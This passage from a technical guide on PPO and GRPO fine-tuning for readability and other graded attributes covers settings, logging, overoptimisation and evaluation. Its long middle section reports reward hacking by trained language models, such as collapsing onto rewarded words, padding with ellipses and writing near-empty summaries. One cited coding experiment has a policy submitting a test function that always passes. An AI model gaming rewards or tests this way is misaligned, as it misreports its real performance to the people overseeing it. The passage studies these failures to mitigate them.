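| Weight of the value loss | 1.0 | Library default | 0.1 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | Below 1, built into the model | 0.7 |

Gu and colleagues' settings are a reasonable start for short rewrites if the discount is changed to 1 and the top-k and top-p limits on sampling are removed during training. Their learning rate for PPO was a tenth of the one they used for SFT. They also clipped rewards at 10, but this has no effect on a combined reward between 0 and 1.

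A target KL copied from another project can be misleading because the same total is spread over more tokens in a longer text. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in some runs with 24-token continuations, or 0.33 nats per token. Over 256 tokens, 8 nats would be 0.03 per token. Some programs also report the average KL per token instead of the total per text.

### One policy or an adapter for each level

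Li and colleagues trained separate policies for levels A, B and C using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Three adapters take little storage, and the frozen model can also serve as the reference model. They prompt only for a simplified version of the sentence, and the choice of adapter determines the level.

With separate adapters, training for one level can't affect another, and each run can have its own KL weight. But every new level needs another run, and no adapter covers scores between two levels. Each adapter must also learn to preserve meaning separately.

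A single policy with the target level in the prompt can handle at least a few levels. Mustakova and Sorokin trained one LoRA adapter for A1, A2 and B1, and their best version, which used DPO, reached the requested level in 87% of texts. Versions trained only to imitate the best candidates tended to drift towards A2, the middle level. None of these papers compared a shared policy with separate adapters on the same task. A shared policy is simpler, so it makes sense to try it first and switch to separate adapters if the levels keep interfering with each other.

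One sign of interference is a policy that ignores the target. Suppose the targets are FRE scores of 50, 70 and 90, and every text scores 70. With a Gaussian reward of width 10, the policy gets an average reward of 0.42. With a width of 20, it gets 0.74, so the wider curve leaves much less to gain from learning to distinguish the targets. The problem is clear from the average score for each target but can be missed in the overall average reward.

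### What the value network needs to see

The value network also needs the target as an input. A review that begins "Amazing food" may lead to an average reward of 0.8 when the target is five stars and 0.1 when it is three. Without the target, the network would predict about 0.45 for both. Most of the five-star texts would then receive a positive advantage and most of the three-star texts a negative one, largely regardless of how well they matched their targets.

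If the prompt names the target, a value network that reads the same prompt receives the target too. Problems can arise when only the policy receives it, for example through an adapter. A single value network shared between Li and colleagues' three adapters would lack the target, because their prompt doesn't mention a level.

Normalisation can cause a related problem even when the target is visible. Many PPO programs divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, and some do the same with rewards. Suppose the advantages for elementary-school targets have a standard deviation of 0.3, because some texts come close and others miss badly, while those for high-school targets have a standard deviation of 0.03, because nearly all the texts are good. If the two groups are the same size and both average zero, the combined standard deviation is 0.21. After division, the typical size of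 an advantage is 1.4 for elementary school and 0.14 for high school, so elementary school, the harder target, dominates the update.

That may be appropriate, since the high-school texts have little left to improve. But the levels share the policy's weights, so a large update for one level can worsen the texts for another that has almost no influence on the batch. Normalising each level separately, as described earlier for rewards, would give both equal influence but could magnify random differences between high-school texts. It is safer to keep the shared normalisation at first, monitor each level separately, and draw more prompts for any level that gets worse.

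### Rewards at the ends of sentences

When a text has several sentences, the judge can also give a reward after each one. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 large and prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Their judge was Perspective, an online classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

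If the toxicity score rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after the second sentence and falls to 0.4 after the third, those sentences earn rewards of −0.4 and 0.1. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, so with no discount, the total differs from the single reward for the whole text only by a constant. PPO has the same objective either way, but the per-sentence rewards also indicate which sentences raised the toxicity score.

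The researchers generated four texts per test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with one reward per text, and 0.081 with rewards per sentence. Perplexity was 9.58, 11.75 and 9.77, in the same order. All figures are averages over three runs. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence rewards, but they required more calls to Perspective.

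The same method would work for a graded attribute if each sentence's reward is the change in how close the text is to the target. Suppose the target is an FRE of 70 and the text scores 50 after one sentence, 62 after two and 68 after three. A Gaussian reward of width 10 gives these versions 0.14, 0.73 and 0.98, so the three sentences receive 0.14, 0.59 and 0.25. But the judge must be reliable on unfinished texts. A star classifier trained on complete reviews may misjudge a review that opens with a complaint and ends with praise.

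Giving every sentence its own full score is riskier because it rewards length. Five sentences worth 0.8 each would earn 4.0, while three would earn 2.4. In a question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the reward that penalized irrelevant passages and kept the rewards for factual sentences and complete information. Answers became 76% longer, and the model started copying large parts of its sources.

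Some attributes can be located even more precisely. Medical terms, for example, have definite positions in an answer, whereas grade level comes from averages over the whole answer. When Qiu and colleagues distributed the reward by the positions of medical terms, the share of these terms was 53% lower on average than with one reward for the whole answer, while the grade level differed by only 3%. A single final reward is enough for a rewrite of one or two sentences.

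### Replacing the value network with a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead compares each text with the others written for the same prompt. The advantage of text i is:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage, which is the text's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group of four texts gets rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. GRPO then makes a clipped update like PPO's and uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model.

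This suits graded attributes well. All the texts in a group share a source and a target, so texts for a hard level aren't penalized by comparison with texts for an easy one. This approach also needs no value network, which might fail to account for the target. Storing and training one takes memory, and predicting a reward that arrives only at the end of a text is difficult. *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2025) cites PPO's need for several models and substantial training data as a reason to develop an alternative, though the one it proposes is based on a different kind of reinforcement learning.

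These savings probably explain why several recent readability studies use GRPO, including those by Song, Qiu, Jeong and their respective colleagues. Software may matter too, since Hugging Face now keeps its PPO trainer in the experimental part of TRL. But the Song and Qiu studies didn't compare GRPO with PPO, so their results don't show which controls readability better.

In GRPO, if all the texts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when every text falls outside a hard interval, or when a saturated classifier gives them all 1.00. A group of four also gives a noisy average, and larger groups take more time to generate. GRPO also applies the same advantage to a whole text, even when one sentence is bad and the rest are good, which matters more as texts get longer.

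Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the effect of β. Song and colleagues used groups of four, a maximum of 200 tokens, a learning rate of 0.000005 and β = 0.2. Without the division, that β would limit the preference ratio to e⁵, or about 150, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes their differences ten times as large but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty is about as weak as it would be with β = 0.02 and no division.

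### What to log

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL divergence should be zero and the ratio q should be 1 for every token. If either value is off, the program has a bug. A common cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same model gives different probabilities each time it runs. Ziegler and colleagues turned it off while training the policy.

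The warning signs in the next table come partly from Hugging Face's advice and partly from the mechanics above.

| Quantity | Normal behavior | Warning sign and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after the KL penalty | Rises, then levels off | Flat from the start: rewards too similar, or β too high |
| KL from the reference model | Positive, rises slowly | Negative: sampling doesn't match the formula. Very high: the policy is collapsing |
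| Average ratio q | Close to 1 | 2 or 0.1: updates too large, often because of the learning rate |
| Share of clipped tokens | Small and steady | Rising sharply: updates too large |
| Value loss | Falls, with some noise | Spikes or becomes undefined: rewards too large or wrongly placed |
| Entropy, the variety of word choices | Falls slowly | Drops suddenly: the policy is repeating a few phrases |
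| Texts that end by themselves | Nearly all | Falling: texts are running into the length limit |
| Judge's average score for each target | Moves towards the target | The same for all targets: the policy ignores the request |
| Average length for each target | Fairly stable | Falling: the policy is deleting content |

The older logging guide in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes a metric for clipping in the value network's loss, where a clipped share of 30% to 60% is common. That range doesn't apply to the policy's tokens.

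A sudden rise in reward is a warning sign if the KL divergence jumps at the same time. Li and colleagues saw both when their policy collapsed into a small set of rewarded words, a failure the next section examines.

A bug can also make the value loss explode. If the code adds the final reward to every token instead of only the last, a 50-token text with a reward of 0.8 has a return of 40 at its first token. The value network then has to predict a quantity that depends mostly on length.

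Texts cut off at the length limit are a particular problem for readability formulas, which may count the unfinished ending as a sentence. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a constant from the reward of any text that doesn't end with the model's stop marker. If rewards range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 ensures that no cut-off text scores higher than a finished one.

Average scores can look good while the writing gets worse, so it helps to save a few complete texts for every target at regular intervals, using the same prompts each time. If the scores look wrong, running the program on a known task can help show whether the error is in the program or the reward. Hugging Face provides the commands and models for one such task, summarising Reddit posts with a model of about one billion parameters. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the PPO version had a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0%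 for the SFT version.

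## How models exploit the judge, and how to limit it

If the judge overrates some kind of bad text, PPO tends to train the model to produce more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the judge's score keeps rising but the text has stopped improving or is getting worse. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

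Punctuation is enough to exploit FRE. This sentence has 24 words and 36 syllables, like the earlier example, so it also scores 55.6:

"The council agreed that the library should stay open on Sunday mornings since many parents in the town cannot visit it during the week."

Cutting it into four with full stops, without changing a word, lifts the score to 73.8:

"The council agreed that the library. Should stay open on Sunday mornings. Since many parents in the town. Cannot visit it during the week."

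The average sentence length falls from 24 words to 6, which raises the score by 18 × 1.015, or 18.3 points. The score is now in the middle-school band, although the text is harder to read. A proper simplification might be "The council will keep the library open on Sunday mornings. Many parents cannot go there during the week." This version scores 66.1. With a target of 70 and a Gaussian reward of width 10, the original sentence earns 0.35, while the fragments and the proper simplification both earn 0.93.

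A grammar check would catch these fragments. Most exploits are harder to foresee, and the right remedy depends on why the judge overrates the text.

### Features that merely correlate with the level

Five-star reviews often contain the word "amazing", and texts for beginners contain many common words. A judge can use such clues to estimate the level of ordinary text, but adding the words to a text doesn't move it to that level. Li and colleagues had this problem with their vocabulary reward, which gave the policy 1 point for each word in its output that was on the target level's word list and 1.5 points for each listed phrase. After a few training steps, the policy generated only a small set of frequent words that earned points.

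They replaced the constant with a reward that depends on how often the policy uses each entry on the list:

r = 1 if p < 1 ÷ m

r = exp(−α × p) if p ≥ 1 ÷ m

Here p is the entry's share of all matches with the list, m is the number of entries, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Words above the target level earn −1. The list for A1 and A2 has 1,076 words, so a word earns its full point if it makes up less than about 0.09% of the matches. If α were 50, a word that made up 1% of the matches would earn 0.61, and one at 10% would earn 0.007.

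The program recalculates p only after each pass through the training data, so repetition can still raise the reward for a while. The formula also favors using every listed word equally often, which natural text never does, so a large α could distort the writing in a new way. Still, the trained policies used a more varied target-level vocabulary than the untrained model in all three bands.

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this problem in a task where a program can check every answer. Their policy completed Sudoku grids written as sequences of numbers, and the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid. In one experiment, 99.9% of the invalid grids in the classifier's training data had a repeated number in the last row. The classifier was right on 99.9% of test grids, but a grid can have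 no repeats in the last row and still be wrong elsewhere. Early in training, the policy generated about 133,000 grids without a repeat in that row. These grids received an average reward of 0.98, but 93% were invalid.

The same thing happened when Pang and colleagues trained a model to translate Chinese into English, using a classifier that scored each word. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the classifier's training data as free of errors. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 afterward. In another run, the policy inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense, and in a third it overused "in accordance with". The researchers suspect the policy would find other words, perhaps less obvious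 ones, if they banned some.

Adding counterexamples to the judge's training data is usually better. For a star classifier, these could be three-star reviews that contain "amazing" and five-star reviews written in restrained language. It is hard to know which features need counterexamples. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for such features inside a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into separate features. They compute how much each feature adds to the score and flag those that add far more than usual on known hacked texts.

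The flagged features identified hacked outputs with over 90% precision. Further training that ignored or penalized those features reduced hacking and kept the model's other capabilities within 3% of their original level. Beigi and colleagues first had to reconstruct the reward from the trained model's behavior, but anyone with access to the judge can skip that step. The method needs examples of the exploit, so it is more useful for repairing a failed run than for preventing the first failure.

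### Errors in the labels

In another Sudoku experiment, the classifier learned from a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, which made 0.05% of the labels wrong. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

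After reinforcement learning, the policy's average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. About 85% of its grids ended in 7. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid got 74.7% of its completions right.

This is close to a worst case. The data had no correctly labelled grids ending in 7 to offset the mislabelled ones, and the researchers chose the KL weight that maximized the judge's score, which favors a weak penalty. But labels for graded attributes can have the same kind of error. If an editor misjudges one article on an unusual topic, every sentence in it gets the wrong grade, and the judge can learn to predict that grade from the topic's vocabulary.

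Random labeling errors do much less harm. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated noisy annotators, whose labels were wrong in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. Mistakes were more likely when two texts were close in quality. Judges trained on these labels still selected better texts as the number of comparisons grew, following nearly the same trend as judges trained on clean labels.

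Random spot checks rarely find a small group of systematic errors. A sample of 200 Sudoku grids would have missed all 500 bad labels about 90% of the time. Using the policy to find these errors is more efficient. After a short PPO run, developers can take the texts with the highest rewards, find the most similar texts in the judge's training data, and have someone check those labels.

### Texts unlike the judge's training data

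In a third version of the Sudoku task, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid.

Pang and colleagues saw a similar failure in summarisation. Their reward came from a classifier that checked whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had 7 tokens. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had 2 tokens or fewer. A nearly empty summary contains nothing false, and the classifier's training data had no examples that marked such summaries as bad.

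Long German-to-English translations became more repetitive during training with BLEURT as the reward, even though the average score on the whole test set improved from 63.9 to 65.5. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of translations. Only 0.02% of those translations were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. On long texts, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and normal ones 42.3.

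A length limit would have stopped the two-token summaries. For a graded attribute, developers can give the minimum reward to any text shorter than the shortest 1% of the judge's training texts or longer than the longest 1%. It also helps to train the judge on empty, repetitive and cut-off texts, with an extra class for "not acceptable at any level". Without this class, a star classifier has to rate every text, even a list of adjectives.

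### Qualities the judge does not measure

Some exploits involve no error by the judge. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write biology abstracts that matched eight requested attributes, such as the research area and the organism studied. Another language model identified each abstract's attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the request. With PPO, the policy began to write single sentences instead of abstracts. Real abstracts in the collection average about 300 tokens, but one 16-word sentence about fruit fly larvae matched all eight attributes. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble a collection of real ones, fell sharply.

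Their remedy adds supervised training to the PPO loss:

L = L(PPO) + γ × L(SFT)

For the SFT part, the starting model writes several abstracts for each request, and the program keeps the one that matches the most attributes. The weight γ starts high and falls steadily during training. With the SFT part added, the policy matched the requested attributes about as well as with PPO alone, and MAUVE stayed high. Most of the added computation goes to generating the extra candidates and computing a second loss. The method only works if the starting model can already write some acceptable texts that match the request.

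When a quality missing from the reward is simple, a direct penalty takes fewer resources. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions in video clips. The reward ignored synonyms, so listing more words carried no penalty and improved the chance of a match. As a result, the model produced long lists. The researchers tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties. If the correct answer has three words and the model lists six, the penalties reduce the reward to 25%, 50% or 61% of its value.

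All three penalties stopped the long lists. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with the mildest, 67.79 with the middle one and 67.60 with the strictest. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The task was recognition rather than writing, but the result suggests trying a mild length penalty first.

In rewriting tasks, the most important quality the judge doesn't measure is usually whether the output keeps the original meaning. The meaning and fluency rewards described earlier partly address this, but each adds another judge with its own weaknesses.

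### How overoptimisation grows during training

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require human ratings at many points in many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against the smaller judges without a KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept rising.

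This curve fitted the gold score well:

R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. R peaks where its slope, a − b × ln d − b, equals zero. This happens at d = exp(a ÷ b − 1), where R is b × d.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations. With b = 0.3, it peaks at 106 nats, with a gain of 3.1 standard deviations. In the experiments, larger judges had a smaller b and almost the same a, so a better judge mainly allows training to go further before the gold score starts to fall.

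If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the formula simplifies to x × (1 − ln x) times the peak gain. The constants drop out, so the table applies to any judge that follows the curve.

| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Same | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

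The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping somewhat early or late costs little.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two processes. The first is noise in the judge's scores. Training favors texts with high scores, and some of those are texts the judge happened to overrate. If the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of the apparent gain is real. This noise inflates the judge's scores but cannot by itself make the gold score fall. The fall probably comes mostly from the second process, in which the policy starts to produce texts unlike those in the judge's training data.

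Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate judge, and found that the same curve fits them. Replacing PPO with DPO therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem either, and may have made it worse.

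Aouad and colleagues worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the judge's data. In their theory, it grows roughly as:

√(min(ln M, K))

Beyond a KL divergence of about ln M nats, where M is the number of comparisons, the judge has too little information to guide further improvement. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 13%.

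They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while growth with the square root of M explained 80.3% and growth with ln M explained 99.0%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact shape. The researchers picked or reweighted texts from a fixed model instead of running PPO. PPO uses more KL for the same improvement, so their law is a better guide to how slowly the limit should rise with more data than to the limit itself.

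### Whether a target inside the scale is safer

All these scaling experiments used rewards where higher is always better. A reward for reaching grade 6 or four stars might be safer because it doesn't reward the policy for going to extremes. If the reward rose with FRE, the best punctuation for the library sentence would be a full stop after every word, which scores 78.9. With a target of 70, this version earns 0.67, less than the four fragments do.

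A target near the middle of the scale also keeps the policy among texts that the judge can grade well, since judges usually have the most training examples there. Noise in the judge's grades also does less harm there. Suppose the starting policy's texts average grade 8, and the judge's errors vary as much as the texts' true grades. Texts that the judge places at grade 4 then have an average true grade of about 6, while those it places at grade 8 average 8. The risk depends on how far the target is from the policy's usual output, so an extreme target can be safe for a policy that already writes at that level.

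But a target does not make the reward better at distinguishing good texts from bad ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge gives many different texts the same score, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can earn equal rewards. Cutting the library sentence into three eight-word fragments gives an FRE of 71.8 and a reward of 0.98, more than the proper simplification earns. The 16-word abstract is a real example, since its reward also depended on matching a request.

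Some rewards for a middle level still push towards an extreme. With a class-probability reward for four stars, the policy can keep adding words such as "solid" and "tasty" to raise the probability, as it might add "incredible" for five stars. It can exploit a ranking judge trained to recognise one CEFR level in the same way. The argument for a target inside the scale is therefore strongest for distance rewards, which stop rising when the score reaches the target.

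Distance rewards also work better with the KL penalty. When the reward has no upper limit, an exploit can score higher than any good text, and its reward can eventually outweigh the penalty. A distance reward is highest at the target, so an exploit can't score higher than a good text that hits the target. If both hit it, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

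This protection fails when the policy cannot reach the target by writing well. If its legitimate attempts score 0.3 and an exploit scores 0.9, PPO will favor the exploit as readily as it would with an unlimited reward. The risk is therefore greatest at the levels where the starting model performs worst. The summaries in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* fit this pattern. They lost much of their information at the easiest reading level, where the SFT model had missed its target by the most. More SFT at these levels may prevent more reward hacking than changing the reward formula.

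### Limiting the KL divergence

The KL penalty is effective against exploits that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model gives a full stop a 0.1% chance at each of the three breaks in the library sentence. If the policy always puts full stops there, each adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. With a KL weight of 0.05, the penalty for all three is 1.04, more than the 0.58 they add to the reward. If the breaks came at more natural places, where a full stop had a 10% chance, the total penalty would be only 0.35, and the exploit would raise the net reward.

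The KL penalty for leaving out content can also be small. After "The pasta was excellent", the reference model might end the review 20% of the time. A policy that always ends there adds 1.6 nats of KL, which lowers the reward by 0.08. The KL penalty therefore does little to prevent fluent texts that leave something out.

The experimental evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the KL weight. A penalty made the run level off sooner, much like stopping it early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. In Pang and colleagues' translation experiments, ellipses spread despite a KL weight of 0.1, and repetition persisted even with strong penalties.

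Strong penalties can also block useful learning. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained without a penalty submitted wrong solutions along with a test function that always passed. It did this in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt. Raising the KL weight suppressed the behavior, but accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues more generally that limiting each token's probability restricts the policy more than necessary.

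The penalty requires one extra pass through the reference model for each text, plus the memory to hold that model. This overhead is small enough to justify using the penalty in every run. But the penalty's weight should be low enough for the policy to reach the target levels, with other defenses against the remaining exploits.

### Early stopping on a held-out judge

The training judge's score keeps rising after the text gets worse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. The score from a held-out judge is useful for this if that judge makes different mistakes. The procedure is to save the policy at regular intervals, generate texts from each saved version on a fixed set of prompts, score them with the held-out judge, and keep the version with the best score.

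With 200 texts and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the reward, the average has a standard error of about 0.02. A difference of less than 0.06 between two saved versions could easily be due to chance. Waiting for two or three low scores in a row is therefore better than stopping at the first drop. The curve is flat around its peak, so the delay should do little harm.

Running this check after every 20 batches of 512 texts adds about 2% to the number of texts generated. The second judge takes more resources than these extra texts. Two judges trained on the same labels will share the errors in those labels. A second Sudoku classifier trained on the same data would also have accepted the grids ending in 7. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models in practice are often substantially correlated, which would make a held-out judge less independent than it looks.

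The best judge for deciding when to stop training is a different kind from the one that supplies the reward, with different labels. If FRE supplies the reward, for example, this second judge could be a regressor trained on human grades. Its scores need a separate average for each target level. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by this judge's score slightly inflates the score of the chosen one, so the final test needs another measure.

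### Judge ensembles

An ensemble uses several judges during training, in the hope that a text overrated by one will not be overrated by the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. According to the paper, the mean offers no real protection, because one judge that greatly overrates a text can still raise the mean enough for the model to exploit.

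In this hypothetical example, one of three judges overrates the first text. The last column subtracts twice the variance.

| Text | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Good text | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the good text, while the other two methods rank the good text higher. The variance penalty does so only if its weight is large enough. With a weight of 1, the exploit would still score slightly higher, at 0.605 against 0.600.

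For a graded attribute, the program should convert each judge's predicted grade into a reward before combining the rewards. Suppose the target is grade 4, and two judges place a text at grades 3 and 5. Their average is 4, so a reward based on the average would be at its maximum even though both judges placed the text one grade off target. Converting each grade with a Gaussian of width 1 gives two rewards of 0.61, so the lower reward is also 0.61. Using the lowest predicted grade would be even worse than averaging, since it would only make the policy write harder texts.

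Ensembles of large reward models take a lot of memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. One way to reduce both is to give a single model several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared this design with three separate judges, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The two designs reached similar gold scores after PPO, and the shared model trained for one epoch instead of three.

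Judges of graded attributes are often so small that running several adds little computation. Three copies of Gu and colleagues' DistilBERT classifier would together be only a quarter of the size of their policy. Shared mistakes are a bigger concern. Three classifiers trained on the same reviews may all associate "amazing" with five stars, and their scores for text that exploits the word would then have almost no variance. A readability formula, a regressor trained on graded articles and a classifier trained on sentences rated by experts are more likely to make different errors. However, the lowest of their rewards would also be noisier, and a single judge that is wrong about a level could prevent the policy from improving at that level, so each judge must pass the acceptance test on its own.

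### Retraining the judge on the policy's texts

The most direct remedy is to have people rate texts the policy has written, add these rated texts to the judge's training data, and run PPO again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new judge for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d, and the fourth 0.29 × b × d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds.

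Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model with seven billion parameters compared pairs of the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, the researchers trained a new judge, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds but never disappeared, and for most versions of the method the gains faded after the third round.

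Training each judge on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The advantage may come partly from having more data. The first judge had only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed with other models, while the fourth had 4,000. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was safest, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

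Four rounds need four sets of labels and four PPO runs. Because the data is pooled, each judge trains on more comparisons than the last, and the four together process 10,000 instead of 4,000. The extra compute is small for a small judge, and human rating is likely to cost more. Repeated rounds also risk what Wang and colleagues call co-adaptation, in which the judge and the policy adjust to each other and can settle on errors that neither corrects.

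The number of rounds may matter less than which texts people rate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that overrates only a few rare kinds of text. The starting model hardly ever produces these kinds, so ratings of its texts will mostly confirm that the judge is accurate, but training then makes the overrated kinds common.

Their solution is to optimise a model against the uncorrected judge first, then rate texts from that model, with extra weight on its less probable outputs. Their theorems cover a simplified problem in which correcting the judge on one text doesn't change its other scores. If 100 kinds of bad text together make up 1% of the starting model's output, the theorems imply that about 1,500 ratings chosen this way fix the judge with 95% probability. Even 7,000 ratings of the starting model's texts would probably leave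 enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. A real judge generalises from one text to similar ones, so both numbers should be lower in practice.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task where the judge rewarded flattery. Correcting the judge with ratings of the starting model's texts did not stop the reward hacking, but their sampling method reduced it. The theory assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which is usually impossible to verify.

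For a graded attribute, this suggests planning to discard the first run. The policy would train until the held-out judge's score had clearly fallen. People would then rate about 300 texts from across all target levels, chosen with a preference for those on which the two judges disagree. The next steps would be to retrain the reward judge on the old and new labels together and restart PPO from the SFT model. This adds one PPO run and a few days of rating. A readability formula can't be retrained on the ratings, so if the first run ends in fragments, the reward needs a second judge that detects them.

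## Testing the model with measures it was not trained on

PPO trains the model to write texts that the training judge scores highly, so a better score from that judge shows that the optimization worked, but not that readers would agree with the score. Reporting that score as the main result is called circular evaluation, because a policy that has learned the judge's mistakes can score as well as one that has learned to write at the requested level.

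In an experiment by Parkar and colleagues, a document editor improved on a measure in its reward but got worse on one outside it. When they removed the penalty for lost meaning, the editor's average gain in FRE, which was part of the reward, rose from 10.1 to 14.2 points. But a score that compares its corrections with those of human editors, which runs from 0 to 100 and was not in the reward, fell from 49.3 to 21.2.

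Circularity can also occur without training. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* had the most success with a prompt that specified which sentence structures GPT-4o should use at each CEFR level. It took these instructions from the same linguistic profiles that it later scored the essays against.

### Four kinds of measurement

A full test needs a held-out judge, measures of meaning preservation and fluency, and human ratings. All four should cover the same generated texts, with separate results for each target level. Otherwise a paper could report good control at one level and good preservation of meaning at another.

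As with early stopping, the held-out judge should differ in type from the training judge, and the final test should not reuse the judge that was used to decide when to stop. A second readability formula shares much of its input with the first. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* used FRE as the reward and also reported formulas that were not in the reward. The improvement from PPO looked large on one of these and almost absent on another. PPO raised the correlation between the requested level and FRE from 0.62 to 0.74. The correlation with the Coleman–Liau index, which uses word length in letters and sentence length, rose from 0.58 to 0.72 (ignoring the sign, since a high index means hard text). The correlation with the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the number of long words, rose only from 0.40 to 0.42.

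The table suggests more independent combinations.

| Quality | Judge in the reward | Judge for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Readability formula | Regressor trained on texts that experts graded |
| Star rating | Classifier trained on Yelp reviews | A different model, trained on reviews from another site |
| Meaning | Embedding similarity | Entailment in both directions, or questions to answer from the text |
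| Fluency | Perplexity | Grammar checker |

The test should also include the SFT model, a current language model prompted with the same targets, and the unedited source as baselines. The source is needed because a policy that barely changes its input would score well on preserving meaning. Human raters in Parkar and colleagues' study gave the unedited drafts 5.0 out of 5 for meaning.

### What RLDE kept out of the reward

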